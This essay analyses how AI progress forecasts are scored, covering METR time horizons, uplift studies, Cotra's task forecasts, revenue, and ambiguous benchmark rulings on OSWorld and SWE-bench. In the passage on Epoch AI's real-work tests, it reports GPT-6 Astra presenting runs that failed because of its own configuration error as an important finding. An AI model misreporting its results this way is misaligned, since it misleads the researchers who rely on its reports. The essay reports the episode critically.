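METR's third set of tasks, from November 2026, includes some more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, the update also covers tasks that depend on judgment, where models did worse. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A forecast that AI would "do a week's work" by the end of 2026 could therefore come true for tasks a computer can check but not for tasks that depend on judgment.

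Fithian warns that the relationship between human time and difficulty may not hold beyond about 30 hours, the time people need for the old suite's longest tasks. If there is another flat stretch between, say, 30 and 100 hours, horizons could grow quickly across that range without much improvement in the models. A steep stretch would have the opposite effect.

### Readings near the top of a suite

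To measure a model's horizon well, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and a fixed suite runs out of them as models improve. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the tasks used to measure the original horizons took people eight hours or less. Suite 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people completing only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

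The longer tasks reduced the uncertainty at first. For Opus 4.5, the top of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate on suite 1.0 to 2.3 times on suite 1.1, but for Opus 4.6 it was 5.5 times.

This made Cotra's forecast almost impossible to score using the tasks it was about. Nearly all of the range between its 20th and 80th percentiles was above 16 hours, the limit of METR's reliable measurements, and the top of that range was longer than any task in the suite. METR could have measured only a very low result well, so scoring the forecast always required a new suite.

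A few tasks can also change the record time horizon substantially. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) recalculates the horizons without them. Most models' 50% horizons hardly change, but Opus 4.6's falls by 40% because it did very well on the public RE-Bench problems. METR thinks those scores are legitimate, but the drop is still a reason not to read much into the difference between 12 hours and, say, 15.

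For very long tasks, it is unclear how to count the hours. METR requires each task to be a coherent unit that people can't easily split up, so a thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task. Cotra argues that most software projects lasting months do split into smaller pieces, which would leave few tasks of that length to test. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR has proposed measuring how long a large team would take, rather than one person. A job that takes one person 160 hours might take a team 40, so a forecast of 100 hours could be right by one measure and wrong by the other.

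### One forecast, several verdicts

Errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans affect every time horizon it calculates. METR averages only the successful human attempts. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account lengthens the estimated task times, which raises the horizons by 28–47%.

METR's own check suggests an error in the opposite direction. Random error in the task lengths flattens the curve relating a model's success to task length. For a model that solves most of the suite, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated horizon is too long. METR suggests that correcting this could lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

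The table applies these adjustments, and the drop Opus 4.6 showed without public tasks, to a year-end result of 40 hours. The researchers estimated them on METR's earlier data, so their sizes may differ on the November tasks.

| Calculation | Adjusted result | Place in Cotra's January forecast |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 40 hours | 80th percentile |
| Correct for random error in task lengths | 28 hours (16–40) | Just above the median |
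| Leave out public tasks | 24 hours | At the median |
| Include failed human attempts | 51–59 hours | Above the 80th percentile |
| Human times all too long or too short by the typical gap between people | 17–92 hours | From near the 20th percentile to far above the 80th |

Depending on the choice of calculation, Cotra's median could be exactly right or less than half the true figure, with no change in what the models can do. A miss of less than one doubling is therefore weak evidence that Cotra misjudged the technology. The natural standard for scoring the forecast is still METR's published central estimate, which is the number Cotra was predicting, and not whichever version is closest to the forecast.

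Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more robust than estimates of the horizons themselves. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried, because an error that lengthens all the horizons by the same factor doesn't change the growth rate. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could affect the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test this. Replacing the tasks had a larger effect, as the move to suite 1.1 shortened the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth.

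The panel's forecasts of the 80% horizon are even more sensitive to the choice of measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with estimates of how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The METR-style 80% horizon for the best model on 1 September 2026 is 26.7 hours, reconstructed from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. OpenAI's internal estimate is about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter, and Google's is about 9 minutes, which is 177 times shorter.

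According to the reconstruction, AI passed the eight-hour mark long before the dates the panel forecast, and the panel's year-end medians were too low by a factor of about eight. Measured against the companies' internal work, the same medians would be at least 15 times too high. However, the panel's question counts only METR's benchmark, so the internal figures don't affect how those forecasts are scored.

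Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. But the size of the gap depends partly on which models are compared. The 26.7-hour figure is for the best model from any company. When Naam compares each company's estimate with a reconstruction for the same model, the ratios fall to 33 and 41. These are still large, but some of the remaining gap may come from the tasks themselves. If more than a fifth of the requests in a company's records are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, no system can reach 80% on them.

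## Were forecasts of practical use wrong in the same direction?

Forecasts of how much AI would help programmers in early 2025 were far too optimistic, even though the AI Digest forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld that year were too low. The evidence comes from a METR trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed or barred AI tools for each task, and tasks took 19% longer when the tools were allowed.

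METR had also asked economists, AI researchers and the developers themselves what to expect. In the table, a speed above 1 means AI saves time.

| Who | Change in time with AI | Implied speed | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | −39% | 1.64 | 58 |
| AI researchers | −38% | 1.61 | 57 |
| Developers, before the trial | −24% | 1.32 | 43 |
| Developers, after the trial | −20% | 1.25 | 39 |
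| Measured | +19% | 0.84 | – |

The 95% interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so all the forecasts were wrong about the direction, even at the interval's lower end. The developers came closest, but after doing the work they still believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time.

This is one result from a few people using the tools of early 2025. Someone who has worked on a project for years also has less to gain from AI than a newcomer, so a forecaster who pictured an ordinary programmer may have been less wrong than the table suggests.

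### What METR's later studies changed

METR repeated the trial in late 2025. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result ruled out a slowdown. The true savings were probably larger, because many developers left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The forecasters of early 2025 may therefore have expected a real benefit too soon.

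From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers instead. The median respondent said AI had made them three times as fast but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. Speed can rise more than value because people start doing things that weren't worth the effort before. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour even though the project doesn't need one.

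Respondents estimated the increase in value for March 2025 at 1.3 times. That is close to the 1.25 that the trial's developers estimated at the time, but the trial measured 0.84. The two groups and the two measures differ, but the comparison gives reason to doubt the newer figures too. If respondents in 2026 overstated their gains by as much as those developers did, a reported doubling would be an actual increase of about a third. METR's staff, who know about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, reported the smallest gains of any group. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may like AI more than most.

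Survey respondents also forecast that in March 2027 the value of their work would be 2.5 times what it would be without AI. They reported that this multiple had risen 54% over the previous year, from 1.3 to 2, so they expected its growth to slow to 25%. The LEAP panel similarly forecast slower growth in time horizons, and AI soon exceeded that forecast. METR hopes to survey the same people again, but that would compare their forecast with another opinion, not a measurement.

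METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that didn't require anyone to work without AI. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The result comes from a single task with an easily measured goal, so it probably overstates how much AI helps. Still, such a large gain from one change of model makes 25% in a year look low.

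### Amodei's prediction about code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. The deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026. Amodei gave no probabilities, so the prediction has no Brier score, but it can still be checked against what happened.

The prediction was wrong if it meant all the code in the world, which is the natural reading. Google, which makes these tools and uses them heavily, said in April 2025 that AI suggestions had contributed to more than 30% of the code its engineers were adding. For the prediction to come true, the worldwide share would have had to reach three times Google's in five months.

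In October 2025 Amodei said the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it works with. By that measure, the forecast was about right, perhaps a few weeks late. But he was judging his own forecast using figures that outsiders couldn't check, and few people who heard the prediction would have taken it to be about Anthropic.

The share of code AI writes is also a poor measure of how much work it does. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day by hand, then starts using AI to produce another 900 lines of tests and throwaway scripts. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the programmer still writes as much as before. Anthropic has since published a measure closer to what people care about, which weights tasks by the time they would take a person and counts how often Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI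 says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Those figures rely partly on ratings by Claude, but if they are roughly right, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic for months while leading almost none of the research and development.

### Cotra's ten tasks

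Cotra's forecasts for 2026 included ten tasks outside software engineering. In each of five categories, she gave AI about an 80% chance of managing one task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of managing a harder one. She reviewed these forecasts as of 13 August on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Category | 80% task | Status | 20% task | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
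| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party for about 20 | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 | Far off |
| Film | Make a coherent four-minute video from one paragraph | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Not done |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

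Cotra estimated that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead, games a bit ahead, and logistics and film about on schedule.

A simple count gives less reason to think the forecasts were too slow. The ten probabilities add up to five expected successes by the end of the year. By mid-August, 60% of the forecast period had passed, so three successes would be on schedule if they arrive evenly. AI had clearly done two of the tasks, probably a third, and a fourth if the mathematics counts. The Olympiad takes place in July, so that success couldn't have come early or late. If nothing more happened before 31 December, the Brier score would be 0.16 without the mathematics paper and 0.22 with it. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect 0.16. Cotra's "30%-50%" is a judgement about how near the other tasks looked. It may well be right,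 but the results alone don't establish it.

In August, agents using software built for Slay the Spire 2 won six of ten runs at the base difficulty and none of 21 at a slightly higher level. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that by October the best models were winning more than 90% of runs at base difficulty. A top player wins at much higher difficulty levels, so this result alone doesn't settle the forecast.

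In mathematics, AI had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions by August, but several people told Cotra that agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model on 6 October. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI. Poor writing could still prevent a "yes", but the mathematics is no longer an obstacle.

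Cotra could find no clear case of an agent planning a birthday party, though she thought AI could already do every component of the task. Fable and Sol, two models that helped with the grading, disagreed about this one. An agent might manage it if someone spent more than the party is worth. Cotra was sure she would have heard if an agent had planned a wedding. At events like these, guests change their minds, caterers don't reply, and nobody can reset the task and try again.

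Cotra also warned that she had picked these tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most work. AI would probably have taken longer to manage ten tasks chosen at random from people's jobs. Some people whose views she respects had told her in January that she was forecasting too much progress, so the typical forecaster may have underestimated progress on these tasks by more than she did.

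### Revenue

Revenue is the clearest case of forecasters underestimating real-world use of AI. AI Digest asked survey respondents to forecast the combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income scaled up to a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and Epoch AI gives the result as $30.4 billion.

Part of the error came from the survey, which listed current revenue as $4.7 billion, using an OpenAI figure from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth of 3.4 times from the listed figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion gives about $22 billion. Measured in doublings, the outdated figure explains nearly half the miss. The rest came from faster growth than respondents expected. Revenue rose about 4.8 times in a year, while many respondents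 had extrapolated from growth of two or three times.

Some respondents might have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, which would have lowered their answers. Epoch AI doubts this mattered much. Of 33 written explanations, nine explicitly referred to annualised revenue and only two clearly referred to the full-year total, though the other 22 were vague.

The same respondents had underestimated Cybench and OSWorld, so here the errors run in the same direction. Their forecast of public opinion, however, was too high. The median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Forecasters in the Metaculus tournament had also slightly overestimated economic indicators, so forecasters don't always underestimate AI's economic importance.

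The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that models become impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible counterexample.

The strength of this counterexample depends on what revenue measures. Customers pay for the help they believe they are getting, and the developers in METR's first trial believed AI was helping them while it slowed them down. Other signs of demand have the same weakness. The median respondent in METR's 2026 survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, and METR calls this evidence weak. Still, a business that renews and expands its contracts for a year has had time to notice whether the tools work. Revenue is therefore probably better evidence of usefulness than any survey answer, though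 it can't show whether agents finish jobs alone.

### Real tasks at Epoch AI

Epoch AI tested that more directly by giving six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grading the output by the standards it applies to its staff. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

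The work still failed the test, because Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of it if an employee had handed it in. In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on the length of the models' answers, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. An experienced researcher would have to catch that error, which would use up some of the time the agent saved. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these newer models did not meet the employee standard either.

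The models did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that need judgement. Training may explain some of this difference. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

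Epoch AI's test makes progress look slower than it is in one respect. Hong and colleagues removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers remove each task once AI can do it, the models will always fail all the remaining ones. A better record of automation would keep and count the tasks AI can already do.

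### Work inside OpenAI and Google

Naam compared company data on internal work with both METR-style horizons and those in the original *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario's 80% horizons are 111 times OpenAI's internal figure and 114 times Google's. These ratios are about three times those Naam found for the reconstructed horizons of the same models. Naam says the gap is widening because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either kind of projection.

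OpenAI's published success rates allow a partial check. They cover research tasks that its staff delegated to agents and the agents finished without human help. The last two rows below come from fitting a METR-style curve through the two success rates, assuming the tasks were about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
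| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points aren't enough to test the shape of a curve, and the 80% figures lie far below the range of the data, although they are close to OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes. With that caution, Naam is right that the 80% horizon has hardly moved. But the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, a doubling time of about five months, which is not much slower than METR's recent trend. Better models may not explain all of the gain, because OpenAI's staff may also have learned which tasks to delegate.

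The level is still far below METR's. If the best models have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks, the gap is a factor of about 18. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible error in the human times could change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is much too small to close the gap.

Task length may be the wrong thing to measure inside a company. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. When success depends this much on the kind of task, the average success rate across all kinds can be low at every length, and the 80% horizon will then be very short even if agents finish some long jobs reliably.

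Critics have raised three objections to Naam's comparison, including that some delegated tasks are impossible and that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the right basis for reconstructing time horizons. The objection to the index matters a lot for Naam's largest ratio, which compares a reconstructed 80% horizon of 26.7 hours with OpenAI's figure. Using the roughly five hours inferred from METR's own results instead reduces that ratio from 133 to about 25, though agents would still do much worse at work than on the benchmark.

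OpenAI also made a forecast about practical use when it set the goal, in autumn 2025, of having an automated research intern by September 2026. It announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had succeeded. It defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were finishing about a third of delegated tasks that take four to eight hours. That result is compatible with the announcement, because the definition allows human help and sets no success rate. But OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition and judged the result, so its announcement is weaker evidence of an accurate forecast than a published benchmark score would be.

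The remaining objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in Naam's data. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before supports this somewhat, but METR had no control group, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Naam objects strongly to the redactions. Unless Anthropic publishes success rates by task length, as OpenAI has, outsiders can't tell whether its agents come closer to the horizons forecasters extrapolated.

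## Why is it often unclear whether a milestone was reached?

Usefulness at work is hard to measure, but even a question about a published test score can be hard to settle. At the end of 2025, the Manifold market on the year's best OSWorld score had plausible answers in three brackets.

### The best OSWorld score of 2025

The market was to follow AI Digest's ruling on the best score "across any method". Manifold's rules allowed any tools but barred unfair advantages over the students who had set the human baseline of about 72%. One example was pass@k, in which the scoring program checks several attempts and keeps the best. The students seemed to have had one attempt each and no access to the scoring. A system also couldn't use more computing power than a person's wages for the same task would buy.

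On 28 July 2025, XLANG Lab, the Hong Kong group that maintains OSWorld, released OSWorld-Verified, which fixed about 300 problems in the test. *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) explains that websites had changed or begun to block automated visitors, some instructions had several reasonable meanings, and the scoring program rejected some correct work. For example, one task is to join two data files, but the instructions don't mention their header rows, so the new scoring accepts any valid approach. XLANG Lab called the release an "in-place upgrade" and made the verified results the leaderboard's default.

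Traders disagreed about whether the repaired version counted. One argued that it shouldn't, because it didn't measure systems to the same standard. On the repaired version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from at most 28% to about 36%, while the score of OpenAI's computer-use agent fell from 36% to about 31%. Lifland, who helped run the survey, at first planned to estimate a score for the original version or annul the question. But new results were appearing only for the repaired version, and by the end of the year that version counted.

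It was also unclear where to look for the best score. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results in two lists. At the end of 2025, the best score was 62.9% on the list of models that work only through the screen, without extra coding tools, and 72.6% on the list of all verified systems. The official site showed the first, shorter list by default, which at least one trader hadn't noticed.

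The 72.6% came from Agent S3, a scaffold that the company Simular built around Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It makes ten attempts at each task and picks one. A trader argued that this isn't pass@k, because Agent S3 has to choose without seeing which attempts would pass. The trader read the rule correctly, but the extra attempts raise the score a lot. An earlier version using only GPT-5 averaged 62.6% with one attempt and scored 69.9% with ten. The students, by comparison, couldn't do each task ten times and hand in the best result.

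The limit on computing power might have been a better objection. According to Dean and Lifland, the students took a median of about two minutes per task. At $30 an hour, that work costs $1, or 10 cents for each of ten attempts. A leading model that processes dozens of screenshots could easily cost more. One trader had noted that the developers of another system didn't report its cost, but the argument over Agent S3 was about pass@k.

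The table shows the best score at the end of 2025 under different readings of the rules. The first row comes from *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* and the last from Steel.dev, a website that tracks verified and unverified scores.

| What counts | Best system | Score | Bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks only | Record in mid-July | 45.2% | 40–50% |
| Leaderboard's default list | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 60–70% |
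| Any verified system, one attempt | UiPath Screen Agent | 67.1% | 60–70% |
| Any verified system | Agent S3 | 72.6% | 70–80% |
| Unverified scores too | OSAgent | 76.3% | 70–80% |

Epoch AI first gave the result as 66.3%, the score Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.5, and later changed it to 72.6%, which moved it into a higher bracket. The market resolved to 70–80% on 17 January 2026, after a trader pointed to AI Digest's published result.

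The new figure doubled the error of the survey's median forecast, from 6.3 points too low to 12.6. On Metaculus, the final estimate from 12 forecasters was 71.9%, which was 5.6 points too high under the first figure and 0.7 points too low under the new one. Prices in the cash-prize version of Manifold's market, which closed in February 2025, implied a median of about 74%. The outcome was at about the 36th percentile of the traders' forecast under the first figure and about the 48th under the new one.

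### When the test changes

Ambiguity often pushes rulings in one direction. A "yes" makes forecasters look slower, and a "no" makes them look faster.

Repairs to a test usually make a milestone more likely to be judged as reached, because most of them stop the test from rejecting correct work. Epoch AI warns in its review of the benchmark that repairs can make models appear to improve when only the test has improved, though OpenAI's agent was an exception to this pattern. XLANG Lab also changed a further 10% of the instructions after July. Another 10% or so of the tasks rely on live websites, so they can become easier or impossible even if XLANG Lab doesn't change them.

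When people stop running a test, its record stops rising, so a milestone on that test is more likely to be scored as not reached. If AI Digest had counted only results on the original tasks and used the last known record of 45.2%, the survey's median forecast of 60% would have been 14.8 points too high instead of 12.6 points too low. Forecasters would have seemed to overestimate progress only because testing had moved elsewhere.

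The result can also depend on how many tasks are counted. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) allows testers to leave out eight tasks that use Google Drive, so some sources count 369 tasks and others 361. A system that solves 253 of the 361 scores 70.1%. If it also attempts the other eight and fails them all, it scores 68.6%, which would have put it in a different bracket of the market.

A question writer can try to avoid these problems by promising to annul the question if the test changes. Manifold's *When in 2026 will OS-World Verified be saturated by AI models?* uses 95% as the threshold for saturation, and resolves to "N/A" if anyone "substantially" modifies or discontinues the benchmark. But XLANG Lab changes the benchmark continually, and the market has no definition of a substantial change.

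In June 2026 XLANG Lab released a successor to OSWorld. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* describes it as a separate benchmark, with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. Developers were still submitting results for the original in July and August, when the record reached 90.2%, so the release alone didn't end the 2026 question.

### When the rules don't limit attempts or computing power

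*AI 2027*'s prediction of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 didn't say how many attempts a system could make. In July 2025, commenters on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* offered three current scores:

- 73% for the best model with one attempt per problem
- 75% for the top entry on the public leaderboard
- 80.2% for Claude Sonnet 4 when it made several attempts in parallel and picked one

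OpenAI's codex-1 had scored even higher, 83.9%, when a problem counted as solved if any of eight attempts passed. The prediction was wrong under every interpretation, missing by about 12 points under the strictest and about one point under the most generous.

Leaving these limits out makes a "yes" ruling more likely, because extra attempts can raise a system's best score but never lower it. Some questions may still reasonably allow several attempts. AI Digest rejected o3's best-of-five score on SWE-bench Verified, but its starting figure for RE-Bench came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best of 128 attempts at each problem.

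The difference is defensible because the human results on RE-Bench also included a best-of-eight score. Claude's 128 attempts cost about $1,300, slightly less than the $1,500 for a typical expert's eight-hour run. AI Digest asked whether the AI system had an advantage that people lacked, which is a better test than counting attempts.

Cotra set no budget for the ten tasks in her 2026 forecasts, but said in her January post on Planned Obsolescence that in unclear cases she would allow the AI to spend about what it would cost to have a person do the task. She expected the budget to matter little, because AI usually either can't do a task at any realistic price or can do it cheaply. That is plausible for most tasks, but less so for a benchmark threshold near the current record, where a few extra points can decide whether the milestone counts as reached, as they did on OSWorld.

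### When developers report their own scores

Anthropic itself reported the 80.9% score that settled the survey's SWE-bench Verified question, according to *Anthropic Rolls Out Claude Opus 4.5* (Kanchwala, 2025). Developers have an obvious reason to want high scores, and XLANG Lab complains that some testers modified OSWorld's tasks to get them.

Developers' figures aren't always higher than independent ones. The table compares the OSWorld-Verified scores of four models that appear in both Steel.dev's list of developers' claims and Yutori's list of verified results.

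| Model | Developer's score | Verified score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.4% | 62.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 72.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.0% | 86.0% |

The only large gap is for Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic tested with revised software, so the difference may have little to do with exaggeration.

Self-reporting can push rulings towards "yes" even when everyone is honest. A question about the best score uses the highest one anybody reports, so if ten developers make honest errors in both directions, the errors that raise a score are more likely to set the record. Accepting only verified scores reduces this problem but excludes any system that nobody has verified.

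Mixing the two kinds of score can also understate progress. On FrontierMath, the survey's starting figure of 24% for o3 came from OpenAI's testing, but the final 40.7% came from Epoch AI's, for an apparent gain of 16.7 points. Measured from Epoch AI's own best score for o3, 18.7%, the gain is 22 points. A scorer who used the smaller gain would make the progress forecasters predicted look faster, relative to actual progress, than it was.

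### When nobody has shown the ability

A system may be able to do something that no one has shown it doing, which may be true of the birthday party milestone in Cotra's forecasts. A developer may also have a result that it hasn't published. If a ruling requires public proof, as Levermore's rulings on "feasible" milestones did, both cases count as "no" and make forecasters look as though they overestimated the pace of progress.

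In July 2025 OpenAI announced ChatGPT agent without giving an OSWorld score. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* took the omission as evidence that the system hadn't reached the scenario's 65%, because companies usually publish their most impressive results. That was a sensible guess, but OpenAI might not have run the test. A missing score is stronger evidence when a company normally reports that benchmark.

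Accepting less than a public demonstration can lead to more milestones being counted as reached. If a task was too expensive to test, Cotra planned to rely on the judgement of friends who know current AI systems well. She called the mathematics paper ambiguous, but wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that the forecast "feels like it's been beaten in spirit", because she had mostly been thinking about the mathematics.

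Her 20% forecast has a Brier score of 0.64 if the mathematics is enough and 0.04 if the paper is required. Her wording requires the paper, but she meant the mathematics to be enough. Other people can check only the wording, though she has good evidence of what she meant.

### When the category disappears

An annulment, like that of the survey's question about persuasion, sounds neutral, but its timing can make forecasters look too slow.

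The survey asked whether each of four kinds of risk would reach a higher level during 2025. Cybersecurity and model autonomy had already done so when OpenAI changed its framework, so the change could affect only the other two questions. AI Digest at first expected to rule both ambiguous.

| Questions scored | "Yes" outcomes expected | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and autonomy only | 1.25 | 2 |
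| With chemical, biological and nuclear risks | 1.55 | 3 |
| With persuasion too, if it had ended "no" | 1.95 | 3 |

The expected numbers are the sums of the median forecasts. Scoring only the two early successes would have made forecasters appear to have expected too little change, and could not have shown that they expected too much. This is another form of the problem with early arrivals, but waiting until the deadline can't fix it.

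The eventual "yes" on chemical, biological and nuclear risks supports the view that forecasters were too slow, since their median was only 30%. But that forecast scores 0.49 only if a judge treats a new category as a continuation of an old one, and otherwise it doesn't count. The autonomy question, which is the most closely related to coding, avoided this dispute only because OpenAI's o3-mini had reached "Medium" before the framework changed.

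### When a word has no threshold

Forecasters can also have trouble interpreting their own wording. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) graded 11 predictions made a year earlier and found several vaguer than they had seemed.

One forecast gave a 60% chance that speech recognition would be "essentially solved". The original post suggested testing this by whether AI did better than people on perhaps seven out of ten benchmarks chosen by experts. Brundage never asked experts for the list, and ruled "no" mainly because noisy rooms, accents and several people talking at once still caused problems. That ruling is probably right in the ordinary sense of "solved", but it wasn't based on the test in the original post.

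Another prediction gave a 60% chance of progress in the video game StarCraft through deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks. Brundage had expected at least one of the top three programs in an annual contest to use it. The fourth-placed program did, and researchers also made progress on smaller parts of the game. Brundage couldn't tell whether the contest result had been a requirement or only an example, but treated it as a requirement and marked the prediction wrong.

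Three more predictions were about scores on a set of Atari games. Brundage ruled them all correct, including one that the median score would be between 300% and 500% of a professional tester's. A system called Ape-X had reached 434%, but it used far more computing power than earlier systems. The best comparable system reached 223%. Marc Bellemare, an expert Brundage consulted, said that with equal computing power the answer to all three would be "no".

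Ten of the 11 predictions were that AI would succeed at something, and their probabilities add up to 6.8 expected successes. The other was that nobody would build human-level AI in 2017. The table shows how the results change with the rulings.

| Rulings | Successes out of 10 | Brier score for all 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Brundage's own | 6 | 0.21 |
| StarCraft also "yes" | 7 | 0.19 |
| StarCraft and speech recognition also "yes" | 8 | 0.17 |
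| Brundage's own, but all three Atari predictions "no" | 3 | 0.30 |

Brundage reported a score of 0.22, but the calculation includes a twelfth prediction that the review had set aside as not applicable. More importantly, the rulings can make the same forecaster look slightly too slow or much too fast. Brundage concluded that all the errors came from expecting too much progress, but several of the predictions had no upper limit, so they could only have failed that way.

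Vague wording can lead to a "yes" as well as a "no". The State of AI Report (2026) graded its own prediction that a Chinese lab would overtake American ones on "a major leaderboard". It counted the prediction as correct because the model Kimi K3 reached first place on a web development leaderboard in July, though it acknowledged that Kimi K3 wasn't the best model overall. One win among many leaderboards is enough for a "yes" on this kind of forecast, whereas a judge can point to any remaining weakness to rule "no" on a forecast that AI will be "human-level" or that a problem will be "solved".

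## How should a forecast with an ambiguous outcome be scored?

How a scorer treats unclear results affects what forecasters should say and how accurate they appear. Suppose a forecaster thinks an AI agent has a 40% chance of clearly reaching a milestone, a 40% chance of clearly missing it and a 20% chance of a disputed result. The table shows which forecast gets the best expected Brier or log score under different policies.

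| If the result is disputed, the scorer will | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Rule that the agent missed the milestone | 40% |
| Annul the question | 50% |
| Count it as 60% reached | 52% |
| Ask a judge who accepts three disputed results in four | 55% |
| Rule that the agent reached the milestone | 60% |

All five answers are honest, because each reflects how the forecaster expects the question to be scored. If nobody announces a scoring policy, forecasters have to guess it, and two people with the same view of AI may give answers 20 points apart.

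The best policy depends partly on why the outcome is unclear. Metaculus labels a question "Ambiguous" if the facts are unclear, for instance because reports conflict, and "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the question doesn't cover them. The facts are unclear if, for example, the outcome depends on whether a lab had an unpublished system that could pass a test. With OSWorld, everyone could see the scores, but the wording left it unclear whether the repaired version counted. Metaculus has used separate labels only since April 2023, so "Ambiguous" in its older records can mean either.

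### What the platforms do

The table gives the rules on four forecasting platforms. The entries for two real-money platforms, Kalshi (a regulated US exchange) and Polymarket, are based on *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026).

| Platform | Who decides | What happens if the outcome is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Staff, or a named council for a few important questions | Staff may cancel the question, and no forecast on it counts |
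| Manifold | Whoever wrote the question, though moderators can overrule them | The writer clarifies the rules or pays out a percentage; only moderators and staff can annul |
| Kalshi | Its own staff | A review committee decides |
| Polymarket | Anyone can propose a result | If someone disputes it, holders of a digital token vote |

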